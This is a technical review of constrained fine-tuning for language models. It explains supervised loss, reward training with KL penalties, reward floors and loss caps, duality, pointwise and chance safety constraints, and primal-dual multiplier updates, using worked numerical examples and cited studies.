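# Fine-tuning language models on a supervised loss and a reward under a constraint

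## Imitation, reward and constraints: what the reader needs first

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this in pretraining, on a very large body of text, and developers then adapt it to a purpose by fine-tuning, which is shorter, further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring function gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually want a model that both answers like the examples and scores well on, say, helpfulness or brevity. Constrained fine-tuning is one way to combine these aims, by optimising one while requiring the other to meet a set level, such as a minimum average score.

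### The supervised loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With $x$ for the input, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the response and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

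Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is the response. If the model gives probability 0.5 to the first token of a two-token response and 0.2 to the second, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Long responses have very small probabilities, so training uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

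An example answer that the model is to imitate is a demonstration. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs paired with demonstrations, the supervised loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The two-token response above contributes $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$, and a response that the model gave probability 1 would contribute 0. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) divides each term by the length of the response so that long ones do not dominate the average.

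Computing this loss requires only the demonstrations. At each position, the model receives the demonstration up to that point, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the demonstration's next token. Because the model generates no text itself, supervised training is stable and takes little compute. However, the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes supervised training as especially vulnerable when the example texts differ sharply from those the model later produces. If the model makes an early mistake, it has to continue a text unlike any demonstration.

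### Expected reward and the policy gradient

A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores a response. It may come from a rule, such as a word count or a check on the answer to a sum, or from a second model that has learned to predict human judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early study from OpenAI, took the second route: they showed people four continuations of a text, asked which was best, and fitted a reward model to the choices. Training then aims to raise the expected reward,

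$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The supervised loss uses responses $y$ from a fixed file, whereas the expected reward is an average over everything the model might write. The model of Ziegler and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ different continuations of a single text. That is too many to score, so the trainer samples some responses from the model and averages their scores. Every update to the parameters changes the distribution of responses, so earlier samples no longer represent the current model.

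The formula that turns scored samples into an update is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The trainer samples a response, scores it, and shifts the parameters in the direction that makes this response more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. The derivation uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, which turns the derivative of a sum over all possible responses into an average over samples. In practice, trainers often compare each score with those of other responses to the same input, so a response that scores below the average gets a negative weight and the update makes it less likely.

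Supervised training follows the same gradient with a weight of 1 on every demonstration. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that the methods differ in two ways, namely where the responses come from and the use of negative weights, which supervised training lacks. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats imitation as a special case of reward training in which the demonstration gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and every other response gets zero. That reward is very large when the model would almost never have written the demonstration unaided. Imitation can therefore move a model far from its starting point, while reward training mostly reweights responses that the model already produces.

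### KL divergence and the penalised reward

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows as $p$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value.

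Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Their objective, in a form that is still standard, is

$$J_\beta(\theta) = J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reward training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They gave several reasons for it. The penalty preserves some variety in the responses, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores mean something. In their style tasks it also did part of the work of defining the task: the human judges rated style only, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form,

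$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a small $\beta$ makes the tilt steep.

In the 2019 work, runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training, an approach that anticipated the later constrained methods. The target was 10 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. They raised $\beta$ by up to 2 per cent per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2 per cent when the divergence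 was below.

### Two stages and two difficulties

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes what became the usual sequence: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations (pairs of instructions and answers), then reward training with a KL penalty towards a reference model. The reference is commonly the supervised model. The order matters. In the experiments of *SRFT* (2025), reward training after supervised training brought substantial gains, while supervised training after reward training gave poorer results on every benchmark. Reward training does not use the demonstrations, so only the starting point and the KL penalty still tie the model to them.

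One difficulty with this arrangement is that developers find the weights by trial and error. The weights are $\beta$ and, when there are several rewards, one for each reward. Dhillon and colleagues describe a developer who needs summaries of under 100 words. She trains a model, checks the lengths, changes the weights and trains again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain why this is worse than ordinary tuning. A fixed penalty, meaning a weight chosen before training and never adjusted, sets how much a change in one quantity counts against a change in another, but doesn't specify the final value of either. Their evidence comes from outside language modelling. A systematic search over penalty weights needed seven full training runs to produce a network in which half the parameters were zero. In a classification task that required an average predicted probability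 of at least 70 per cent for one class, they tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave 54 per cent or less and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that works.

Adding the supervised loss to the reward objective in a single stage brings back the same problem. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, training on the sum with a fixed weight of 1 did worse than training on the reward alone. The trial covered only that weight, so it is stronger evidence against relying on a default weight than against combining the two objectives.

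The other difficulty is that reward training can undo what the supervised stage taught. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove a version of this. They assume that the supervised model matches the distribution of the demonstrations exactly and that reward training then reaches the closed-form optimum above. The supervised loss changes by

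$$C(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big] \;\geq\; 0.$$

Reward training cannot lower the supervised loss of a model that matches the demonstrations, because that loss is already as low as possible. The formula gives the size of the increase, which equals the KL divergence from the supervised model to the reward-trained one. Suppose the demonstrations for some input split evenly between two answers, and the reward is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The supervised loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, reward training raises the probability of the first answer to 73 per cent and the loss to 0.81. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability rises to 98 per cent and the loss to 2.02.

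Niu and colleagues also ran a small test in which Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, judged whether English sentences were grammatical. When reward training followed supervised training, the supervised loss jumped at the start and ended above the untuned model's. When supervised training came second, it cut accuracy to about 67 per cent, below the untuned model's 69 per cent. The test covered only one small model and one dataset, and a higher supervised loss does not necessarily mean worse judgements, because the loss also depends on wording and format.

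Reward training erodes the fit to the demonstrations here, but the evidence suggests that it preserves a model's wider abilities better than supervised training does. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods, with dozens of settings, to fine-tune a model of 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At equal performance on the new task, the reward-trained models kept more of their earlier skills. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted the forgetting fairly well under either method (a quadratic fit explained 71 per cent of the variance). In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) saw a related pattern in a card game that tests arithmetic. On a variant with altered card values, one model's success rate peaked at 17.5 per cent early in supervised training, fell to 9.0 per cent by the end, and recovered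 to 15.4 per cent with reward training, which somewhat reduced accuracy on the original game. Their preprint still contains drafting notes, so the figures deserve some caution.

So each stage harms the other. Niu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should treat the two stages as one joint optimisation problem, but that conclusion does not specify how to formulate the problem.

### Constraints, multipliers and slack

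A constrained problem names one quantity to minimise and a limit that another must respect:

$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta) \leq \epsilon.$$

In fine-tuning, $f$ might be the supervised loss and the limit a reward floor, the minimum average reward that the developer will accept. The standard treatment introduces a multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, a weight on the constraint, and combines the two parts in the Lagrangian

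$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = f(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(g(\theta)-\epsilon\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With a fixed penalty the developer chooses $\lambda$, but under a constraint the limit $\epsilon$ determines it.

A cook wants the cheapest dinner with at least 30 grams of protein. If the cheapest dinner already has 40 grams, the requirement changes nothing, and its multiplier is zero. If the cheapest dinner has 20 grams and each further gram costs 3 pence, the cook buys ten more grams and stops at 30. The multiplier is then 3 pence per gram, the amount the bill would rise if the requirement went up by a gram. This pattern is called complementary slackness. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with exact equality. In symbols, $\lambda\,(g(\theta)-\epsilon) = 0$ at the solution.

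If a fixed penalty replaces the requirement, the cook counts each gram of protein as a credit of a set number of pence. With a credit of 2 pence, she buys no extra protein and stays at 20 grams. With 4 pence, every extra gram is worth more than it costs, so she buys far more than 30. At exactly 3 pence, 20, 30 and 50 grams are equally good. The credit also still rewards extra protein when the cheapest dinner already has 40 grams. Dhillon and colleagues likewise point out that when a model is already harmless enough, a weighted sum still rewards more harmlessness, whereas a satisfied constraint has no effect.

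The right multiplier is seldom known in advance, so many methods adjust it during training, raising it while the model violates the constraint and lowering it when there is slack. For language models, this approach lacks the classical guarantees. The conditions that Karush set out in a master's thesis in 1939, and that Kuhn and Tucker published in 1951, establish a global optimum when the problem is convex (roughly, when the loss is shaped like a single bowl), and neural network training is not convex. Non-convexity also causes problems for fixed penalties. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit between 0 and 1. Every fixed weight sends $x$ to one end of the interval, but the correct answer lies in between. Ramirez and colleagues still regard a penalty as the better description of what the developer wants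 when a quantity is a mild preference with no natural threshold.

The supervised loss and the expected reward, as written above, are for single-turn training, in which the model gives one response to an input and nothing that happens afterwards affects the loss or the reward. The input can still be the earlier part of a conversation, as in the dialogues that Dhillon and colleagues cut into pairs of prompt and response. In multi-turn training, the model takes part in whole conversations, where each response affects what the user says next, and the reward accumulates over the turns.

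## Choosing what to optimise and what to constrain

A developer who has both demonstrations and a reward function can put both in the objective, minimising the supervised loss minus a fixed multiple of the reward, or can optimise one of them under a constraint. The constrained version can minimise the supervised loss while keeping the average reward above a floor, or maximise the reward while limiting the supervised loss or the KL divergence from a reference model. Some methods don't use the demonstrations at this stage and maximise one reward subject to limits on others.

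### A fixed penalty for low reward

The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) - w\,J(\theta),$$

where the developer chooses the weight $w \geq 0$ before training. OpenAI used a close relative of this sum for InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that it trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reward training had made the models worse on public language-processing benchmarks, so OpenAI added a term for ordinary text $z$ from the pretraining data:

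$$\max_\theta\; J_\beta(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $J_\beta$ is the reward with its KL penalty, as in the previous section, and the new term is the negative of the supervised loss on pretraining text. Without the KL penalty, dividing by $\gamma$ gives the weighted sum above with $w = 1/\gamma$, except that pretraining text replaces demonstrations. The extra term was meant to protect abilities the model already had, and it made little difference to how often human raters preferred the model's answers.

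A weighted sum needs no threshold and works with an ordinary training run. It suits the mild preferences for which Ramirez and colleagues also favour a penalty. The drawback is still the choice of $w$, which depends even on the scale of the reward. If you double every score, you have to halve the weight to get the same model.

### A floor under the reward

Dhillon and colleagues keep the supervised loss as the objective and turn each reward into a requirement:

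$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] \geq b_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,k.$$

The demonstrations define the task, and each floor $b_i$ is in the units of its own reward, such as words or points on a rating scale. Developers already check trained models against minimum standards of this kind, and the formulation makes those standards part of the training problem. It also merges supervised and reward training into one stage. The supervised loss keeps the model close to the demonstrations throughout, so training doesn't need a KL penalty or the memory and time that a frozen reference model would take. Training still has to generate and score responses to check whether the average reward is above the floor.

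Response length shows what a floor can express that a weighted sum of rewards cannot. Suppose responses should average between 50 and 100 tokens. Dhillon and colleagues use two rewards for such a range, the length and the negative of the length, with floors of 50 and −100. If a developer adds the two rewards with equal weights, they cancel. With unequal weights, what remains is a push towards longer or shorter text, and neither end of the range appears anywhere in the objective. Some net push might still bring the average length into the range once it competes with the supervised loss, but the developer would have to find it by trial and error. (Dhillon and colleagues enforce their floors with a log barrier, a term that grows steeply as the average reward comes close to the floor.)

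### When a fixed weight gives the same answer

A fixed weight and a reward floor look like different problems, but under fairly mild conditions they have the same solution. The argument considers all possible policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to responses, whether or not a particular network could represent it. Take two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and mix them: for each input, use $\pi_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. The mixture is also a policy. Its expected reward is the corresponding average of the two expected rewards, because expected reward is a sum of probabilities multiplied by scores:

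$$J(\alpha\pi_1 + (1-\alpha)\pi_2) = \alpha J(\pi_1) + (1-\alpha) J(\pi_2).$$

For the supervised loss, the equality becomes an inequality:

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\alpha\pi_1 + (1-\alpha)\pi_2) \leq \alpha L_{\text{sup}}(\pi_1) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{sup}}(\pi_2).$$

Expected reward is linear in the policy, and the supervised loss is convex. For example, if one policy gives a demonstration probability 0.1 and another gives it 0.5, their losses are 2.30 and 0.69, which average 1.50. An even mixture of the two policies gives the demonstration probability 0.3 and has a loss of 1.20, which is below that average. Dividing each demonstration's loss by its length, as Dhillon and colleagues do, changes how much each demonstration counts but leaves the loss convex.

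Minimising a convex loss subject to a linear floor is a convex problem. If at least one policy with a finite supervised loss earns strictly more than the floor (Slater's condition), then there is no gap between the constrained optimum and the best value that a suitable weighted sum can reach (strong duality). Some multiplier $\lambda^* \geq 0$ then exists for which the constrained optimum also minimises $L_{\text{sup}} - \lambda^* J$. A developer who happened to set $w = \lambda^*$ would get the constrained solution from an ordinary weighted sum.

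For responses that occur among the demonstrations, the solution has a simple form. Writing $\mathcal{D}(y\mid x)$ for the share of demonstrations for input $x$ that give response $y$, and setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\mathcal{D}(y\mid x)}{\eta(x) - \lambda^* r(x,y)},$$

where $\eta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\lambda^* = 0$ the model copies the demonstrations. A larger multiplier shrinks the denominator more for high-reward responses than for low-reward ones, and so favours them. The right multiplier depends on the demonstrations, the rewards and the floor, so a change in any of them can change it.

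A problem with a single input and two responses makes this concrete. Response A has reward 0, response B has reward 1, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives B, which makes $p$ the expected reward as well. If a share $q$ of the demonstrations choose B, the supervised loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose first that 10 per cent of the demonstrations choose B. The supervised loss has its minimum, 0.325, at $p = 0.10$. A reward floor of 0.3 raises $p$ to 0.30 and the loss to 0.441. The multiplier is the slope of the loss at that point, $0.2/0.21 \approx 0.952$. Using it as a fixed weight and minimising $L(p) - 0.952\,p$ without the constraint also gives $p = 0.30$.

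The developer now collects better demonstrations, 60 per cent of which choose B. Copying them already gives an expected reward of 0.60, twice the floor, so the constraint is inactive and its multiplier falls to zero. The model settles at $p = 0.60$ with a supervised loss of 0.673. The old weight of 0.952 was correct only for the first set of demonstrations. Keeping it moves the model to $p = 0.77$ and raises the loss to 0.744, which is not needed to meet the developer's requirement.

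A penalty that applies only to violations avoids this fault. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, use one to train a model that takes images as well as text. They minimise the supervised loss on good responses subject to a bound on the average loss of bad ones, and they enforce the bound with a fixed weight on any shortfall. Once the model meets the bound, the penalty is zero. The same device in the two-response problem would be

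$$\min_p\; L(p) + w\,\max(0,\; 0.3 - p).$$

With the first set of demonstrations, every weight of 0.952 or more gives exactly $p = 0.30$. With the second, the penalty has no effect. The developer only needs a large enough weight, which is much easier to find than an exact one. But training uses only the averages of small batches. Some of these fall below the floor by chance even when the true average is above it, and a large weight amplifies this noise.

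Zhang and colleagues' formula is also an example of a constraint written in the wrong direction. They want the model to keep some probability on the bad responses, so that it does not become overconfident. Their printed inequality requires the average loss on those responses to be *at least* a constant, but a high loss means a low probability, so the inequality pushes the probability of the bad responses down.

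The argument from convexity is incomplete, because a developer adjusts the parameters of a network and cannot choose freely among all policies. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not produce a mixture of their policies. For this reason, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) hold in *Every Sample Counts* that the non-convexity of neural networks prevents strong duality. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) claims strong duality for parameterised policies as well, under Slater's condition. That condition cannot be enough by itself, because Ramirez and colleagues' problem of minimising $\cos x$ with a limit on $\sin x$ satisfies it over a convex range of $x$, yet no fixed weight gives the right answer. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that the duality gap is zero over a general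 class of policies and close to zero for sufficiently rich parameterisations. A large language model can represent a great many policies, so the convex picture is a reasonable guide to what a fixed weight can do, though not a guarantee.

### A cap on the supervised loss or on a divergence

A developer who cares most about the reward can maximise it and limit how far the model departs from the demonstrations:

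$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) \leq c.$$

In the two-response problem with the first set of demonstrations, a cap of 0.441 on the supervised loss gives $p = 0.30$, the same answer as a reward floor of 0.3. The multiplier is now $1/0.952 = 1.05$, because it measures reward per unit of loss rather than loss per unit of reward. Varying the cap gives the same set of best compromises as varying the floor.

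A fixed cap on the supervised loss can become impossible to satisfy when the demonstrations change. Suppose the cap is 0.441, chosen for a first set of demonstrations whose lowest attainable loss is 0.325. If 60 per cent of the demonstrations in a second set choose B, no policy has a supervised loss below 0.673, so none can meet the cap. Part of the loss comes from disagreement among the demonstrations, and no model can remove it. A more robust cap limits the excess over the lowest attainable loss, which was $0.441 - 0.325 = 0.116$ for the first set. Allowing the same excess on the second set gives a policy that chooses B with probability $p = 0.81$.

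| Formulation | $p$ when 10% of demonstrations choose B | $p$ when 60% choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.952 on the reward | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Reward floor of 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cap of 0.116 on the excess supervised loss | 0.30 | 0.81 |

When copying the demonstrations already earns enough reward to meet the floor, training with a reward floor only minimises the supervised loss, whereas training with a loss cap keeps increasing the reward until the loss reaches the cap. The extra reward is desirable if it measures something real, such as whether a program runs. If the reward comes from an imperfect model of human judgement, the floor is the more cautious option because it doesn't push the reward above the required level.

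In practice, most methods of this type cap the KL divergence from a reference model instead of the supervised loss. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, working mainly at Meta, maximise a reward under the limit

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \leq \text{KL}_{\max},$$

and allow a different maximum for each task. The target divergence that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 was an early relative of this cap.

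The excess supervised loss is the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues instead cap the KL divergence from the model to the reference. This grows large if the model often writes what the reference would almost never write, but dropping some of what the reference does write adds fairly little to it. Suppose the reference model in the two-response problem copies the first set of demonstrations and gives B 10 per cent of the time. A model that always gives B has a KL divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ from the reference. Any cap above that value would let the model stop giving the response that 90 per cent of the demonstrations chose, which no finite cap on the supervised loss would allow.

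Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, add a supervised loss to reward training. A reference model corrects the errors in each response from the model in training and keeps the correct parts word for word. The supervised loss then trains the model towards the corrected version. Ma and colleagues call this a dynamic constraint, because it is weak when a response has no errors and strong when the response is degenerate. However, the supervised loss has no explicit cap, and the demonstrations are rewritten versions of the model's own output, so the method protects fluency and correctness more than fidelity to a fixed set of examples.

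### Limits on other rewards, without demonstrations

Many constrained methods for language models contain no supervised loss. They start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and solve

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c_i(x,y)\big] \leq \tau_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

where each cost $c_i$ is a score for something unwanted and $\tau_i$ is the most that the developer will accept on average. *Safe RLHF* (2023) is the best-known example. Its reward model scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model scores harm, with positive values for harmful responses. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies the same structure to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It minimises the length of the response while keeping accuracy within a set tolerance of a reference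 model's accuracy.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring constraints to a weighted sum of rewards. First, a weighted sum applies the same weights to every prompt. A mixture of 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness may work for innocent questions but still produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Second, reward models have known faults. They may give a high score to a wrong answer in mathematics or to a needless refusal. Constraints can rule out such responses directly, so Xu and colleagues require mathematical answers to be correct and harmless questions to get a reply. Rules and language models check whether each response complies.

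Without a supervised loss, the objective loses its curvature. Suppose that answering a question has reward 1 and cost 1, refusing has reward and cost 0, and the average cost must not exceed 0.3. The best policy answers 30 per cent of the time. A fixed weight on the cost works like the cook's credit for protein in the previous section. Below 1 the model always answers, above 1 it always refuses, and at exactly 1 every mixture is equally good. So no fixed weight singles out the right policy, although strong duality holds. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the optimal multiplier "may be uninformative about the optimal policy". The earlier two-response problem avoided this because the supervised loss was curved, which gave each weight its own best $p$.

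A KL penalty restores the curvature. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) maximise reward minus a KL penalty and require the model to beat a reference model on each safety score by a set margin. Let $h$ be the amount by which a response exceeds that requirement. For any multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy over all policies is the closed form from the previous section with $r + \lambda h$ in place of $r$. Strong duality holds if some policy strictly exceeds every margin. Because this solution depends only on the reference model and the scores, Huang and colleagues can estimate the right multiplier from scored samples before training, then train once with that weight. They stress that an arbitrary fixed weight may not give the constrained optimum.

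The fixed-weight trials in *Safe RLHF* fit this account. They replaced the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did, with GPT-4 as the judge. The trials show that the weight is hard to pick, but a good fixed weight may still exist, since they tested none between 2 and 5. The objective stated in *Safe RLHF* has no KL term, but *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the method with one, and in that version some fixed weight should in principle match the constrained optimum.

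For a developer with good demonstrations, the main drawback of this formulation is that the demonstrations no longer directly influence training. A constraint on harm does not prevent the worsening fit to the demonstrations that Niu and colleagues described, unless losing the demonstrated behaviour also increases the measured harm.

### Average, pointwise and chance constraints

The formulas so far mostly limit averages, and an average can hide bad individual responses. Dhillon and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint on a reward. An average constraint requires

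$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \geq b.$$

A pointwise constraint, which they call uniform, requires $r(x,y) \geq b$ for every input and every response that the model produces. A chance constraint allows a small share $\epsilon$ of failures:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) \geq b\big] \geq 1 - \epsilon.$$

If every response reaches the floor, then so does the average, and the chance constraint holds for any $\epsilon$. But the average can reach the floor even when most responses miss it. With a floor of 1, for example, the average constraint holds if nine responses in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 10. The chance constraint can also hold when the average is below the floor. With the same floor and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it holds if 95 per cent of responses score 1 and the rest score −100, although the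 average is about −4.

Dhillon and colleagues point out that a chance constraint is an average constraint on a different reward, which is 1 when the response reaches the floor and 0 when it does not. Any method for average constraints can therefore handle it. However, a response just below the floor gets the same reward as one far below it, so improvements that stay below the floor do not increase the reward.

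People usually want pointwise constraints for safety, but these are the hardest to satisfy. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so a strict pointwise floor fails if even one possible response falls below it. *Safe RLHF* starts from the requirement that no response has a positive harm score, then replaces it with a limit on the average score because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every response is safe. The average limit includes an adjustable margin $d$, which indirectly controls how often harmful responses occur. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of constraint, defining safety for each pair of prompt and response but calling the usual limit an "expected safety constraint". Xu and colleagues require that a response pass all the judges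 with probability 1, which is a chance constraint with $\epsilon = 0$ and amounts to a pointwise one. In practice, training can only sample responses and favour those that pass.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets even the average limit, and it provides a probabilistic guarantee. This guarantee concerns the probability that training produces a model that satisfies the constraint, whereas the probability in a chance constraint is over the individual responses of one model. A developer could therefore be 95 per cent confident that a model's average harm is acceptable without having any limit on its worst answers.

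Hounie and colleagues make pointwise constraints more tractable by attaching one to each training example and bounding the probability of particular responses. In their safety task, the objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model. The probability of a specified refusal must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless prompt. The trainer can compute these probabilities without sampling. However, the guarantee is narrower, because a model might avoid the specified refusal and still write something harmful, or refuse a harmless question in different words.

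With pointwise constraints, a fixed weight shared by every example cannot generally reproduce the constrained solution, even over all policies. An average constraint has one multiplier, while pointwise constraints have one for each example, large for hard examples and zero for easy ones. In a task that ranks search results, Hounie and colleagues found that a larger fixed penalty or a tighter average limit reduced the typical violation but hardly changed the worst ones. The average constraint loss over the worst 5 per cent of test examples was 120 with an average constraint and 2.4 with pointwise constraints. In the safety task, the corresponding losses were 0.31 and 0.09.

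In both tasks, the pointwise models also did better on the objective. At the same threshold, pointwise constraints allow fewer policies than an average constraint, so the best achievable objective on the same data cannot be better. The advantage must come from differences in the thresholds, in how well each optimiser worked, or in how well the models generalised to test data. The experiments used models of up to about 7 billion parameters and ran each method with its own settings, so they are good evidence that average constraints neglect the hardest examples, but weaker evidence that stricter constraints don't worsen the objective.

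One mislabelled example can make a set of pointwise constraints impossible to satisfy. Hounie and colleagues therefore relax each threshold by an amount $u(x,y)$ and add a penalty $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u(x,y)^2]$ to the objective, where $\beta$ now sets how heavily relaxation is penalised. The squared term penalises large violations disproportionately more than small ones, and a very large $\beta$ brings back the strict constraints. The developer must again choose a weight, but it now controls only how strictly the limits apply to difficult examples.

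## Solving the constrained problem during training

The right weight on a constraint is seldom known in advance, so the methods below set it during training. Primal-dual training adjusts the weight after each model update. A log barrier computes it from the distance between the average reward and the floor. An augmented Lagrangian can keep a separate weight for every training example. AMFT learns a balance between imitation and reward without a floor.

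### Primal-dual training

For a supervised loss with a reward floor $b$, the Lagrangian is $L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) + \lambda\,(b - J(\theta))$. Training repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the supervised loss on a batch of demonstrations.
2. Sample responses from the model, score them, and use the scores to estimate the average reward $J$ and its policy gradient.
3. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{sup}}(\theta) - \lambda \nabla J(\theta)\big)$.
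4. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(b - J(\theta))\big)$.

The multiplier rises while the average reward is below the floor and falls while it is above, but never goes below zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* fits many constrained methods for language models into this template. They differ mainly in how far they train the model between multiplier updates, which can be a few gradient steps, many steps, or all the way to a closed-form optimum.

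The step size $\eta_\lambda$ is hard to choose, as the two-response problem from the previous section shows. With 10 per cent of the demonstrations choosing B and a floor of 0.3, the constrained optimum is $p = 0.30$ and its multiplier is 0.952. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and the model fully minimises the weighted loss before each multiplier update. With $\eta_\lambda = 1$, $p$ rises slowly from 0.10 to 0.29 over ten updates. With $\eta_\lambda = 3$, it reaches 0.300 after three updates. With $\eta_\lambda = 8$, the first update raises the multiplier to 1.6 and $p$ to 0.50. The reward is now as far above the floor as it was below, so the next update returns the multiplier to zero and $p$ to 0.10, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

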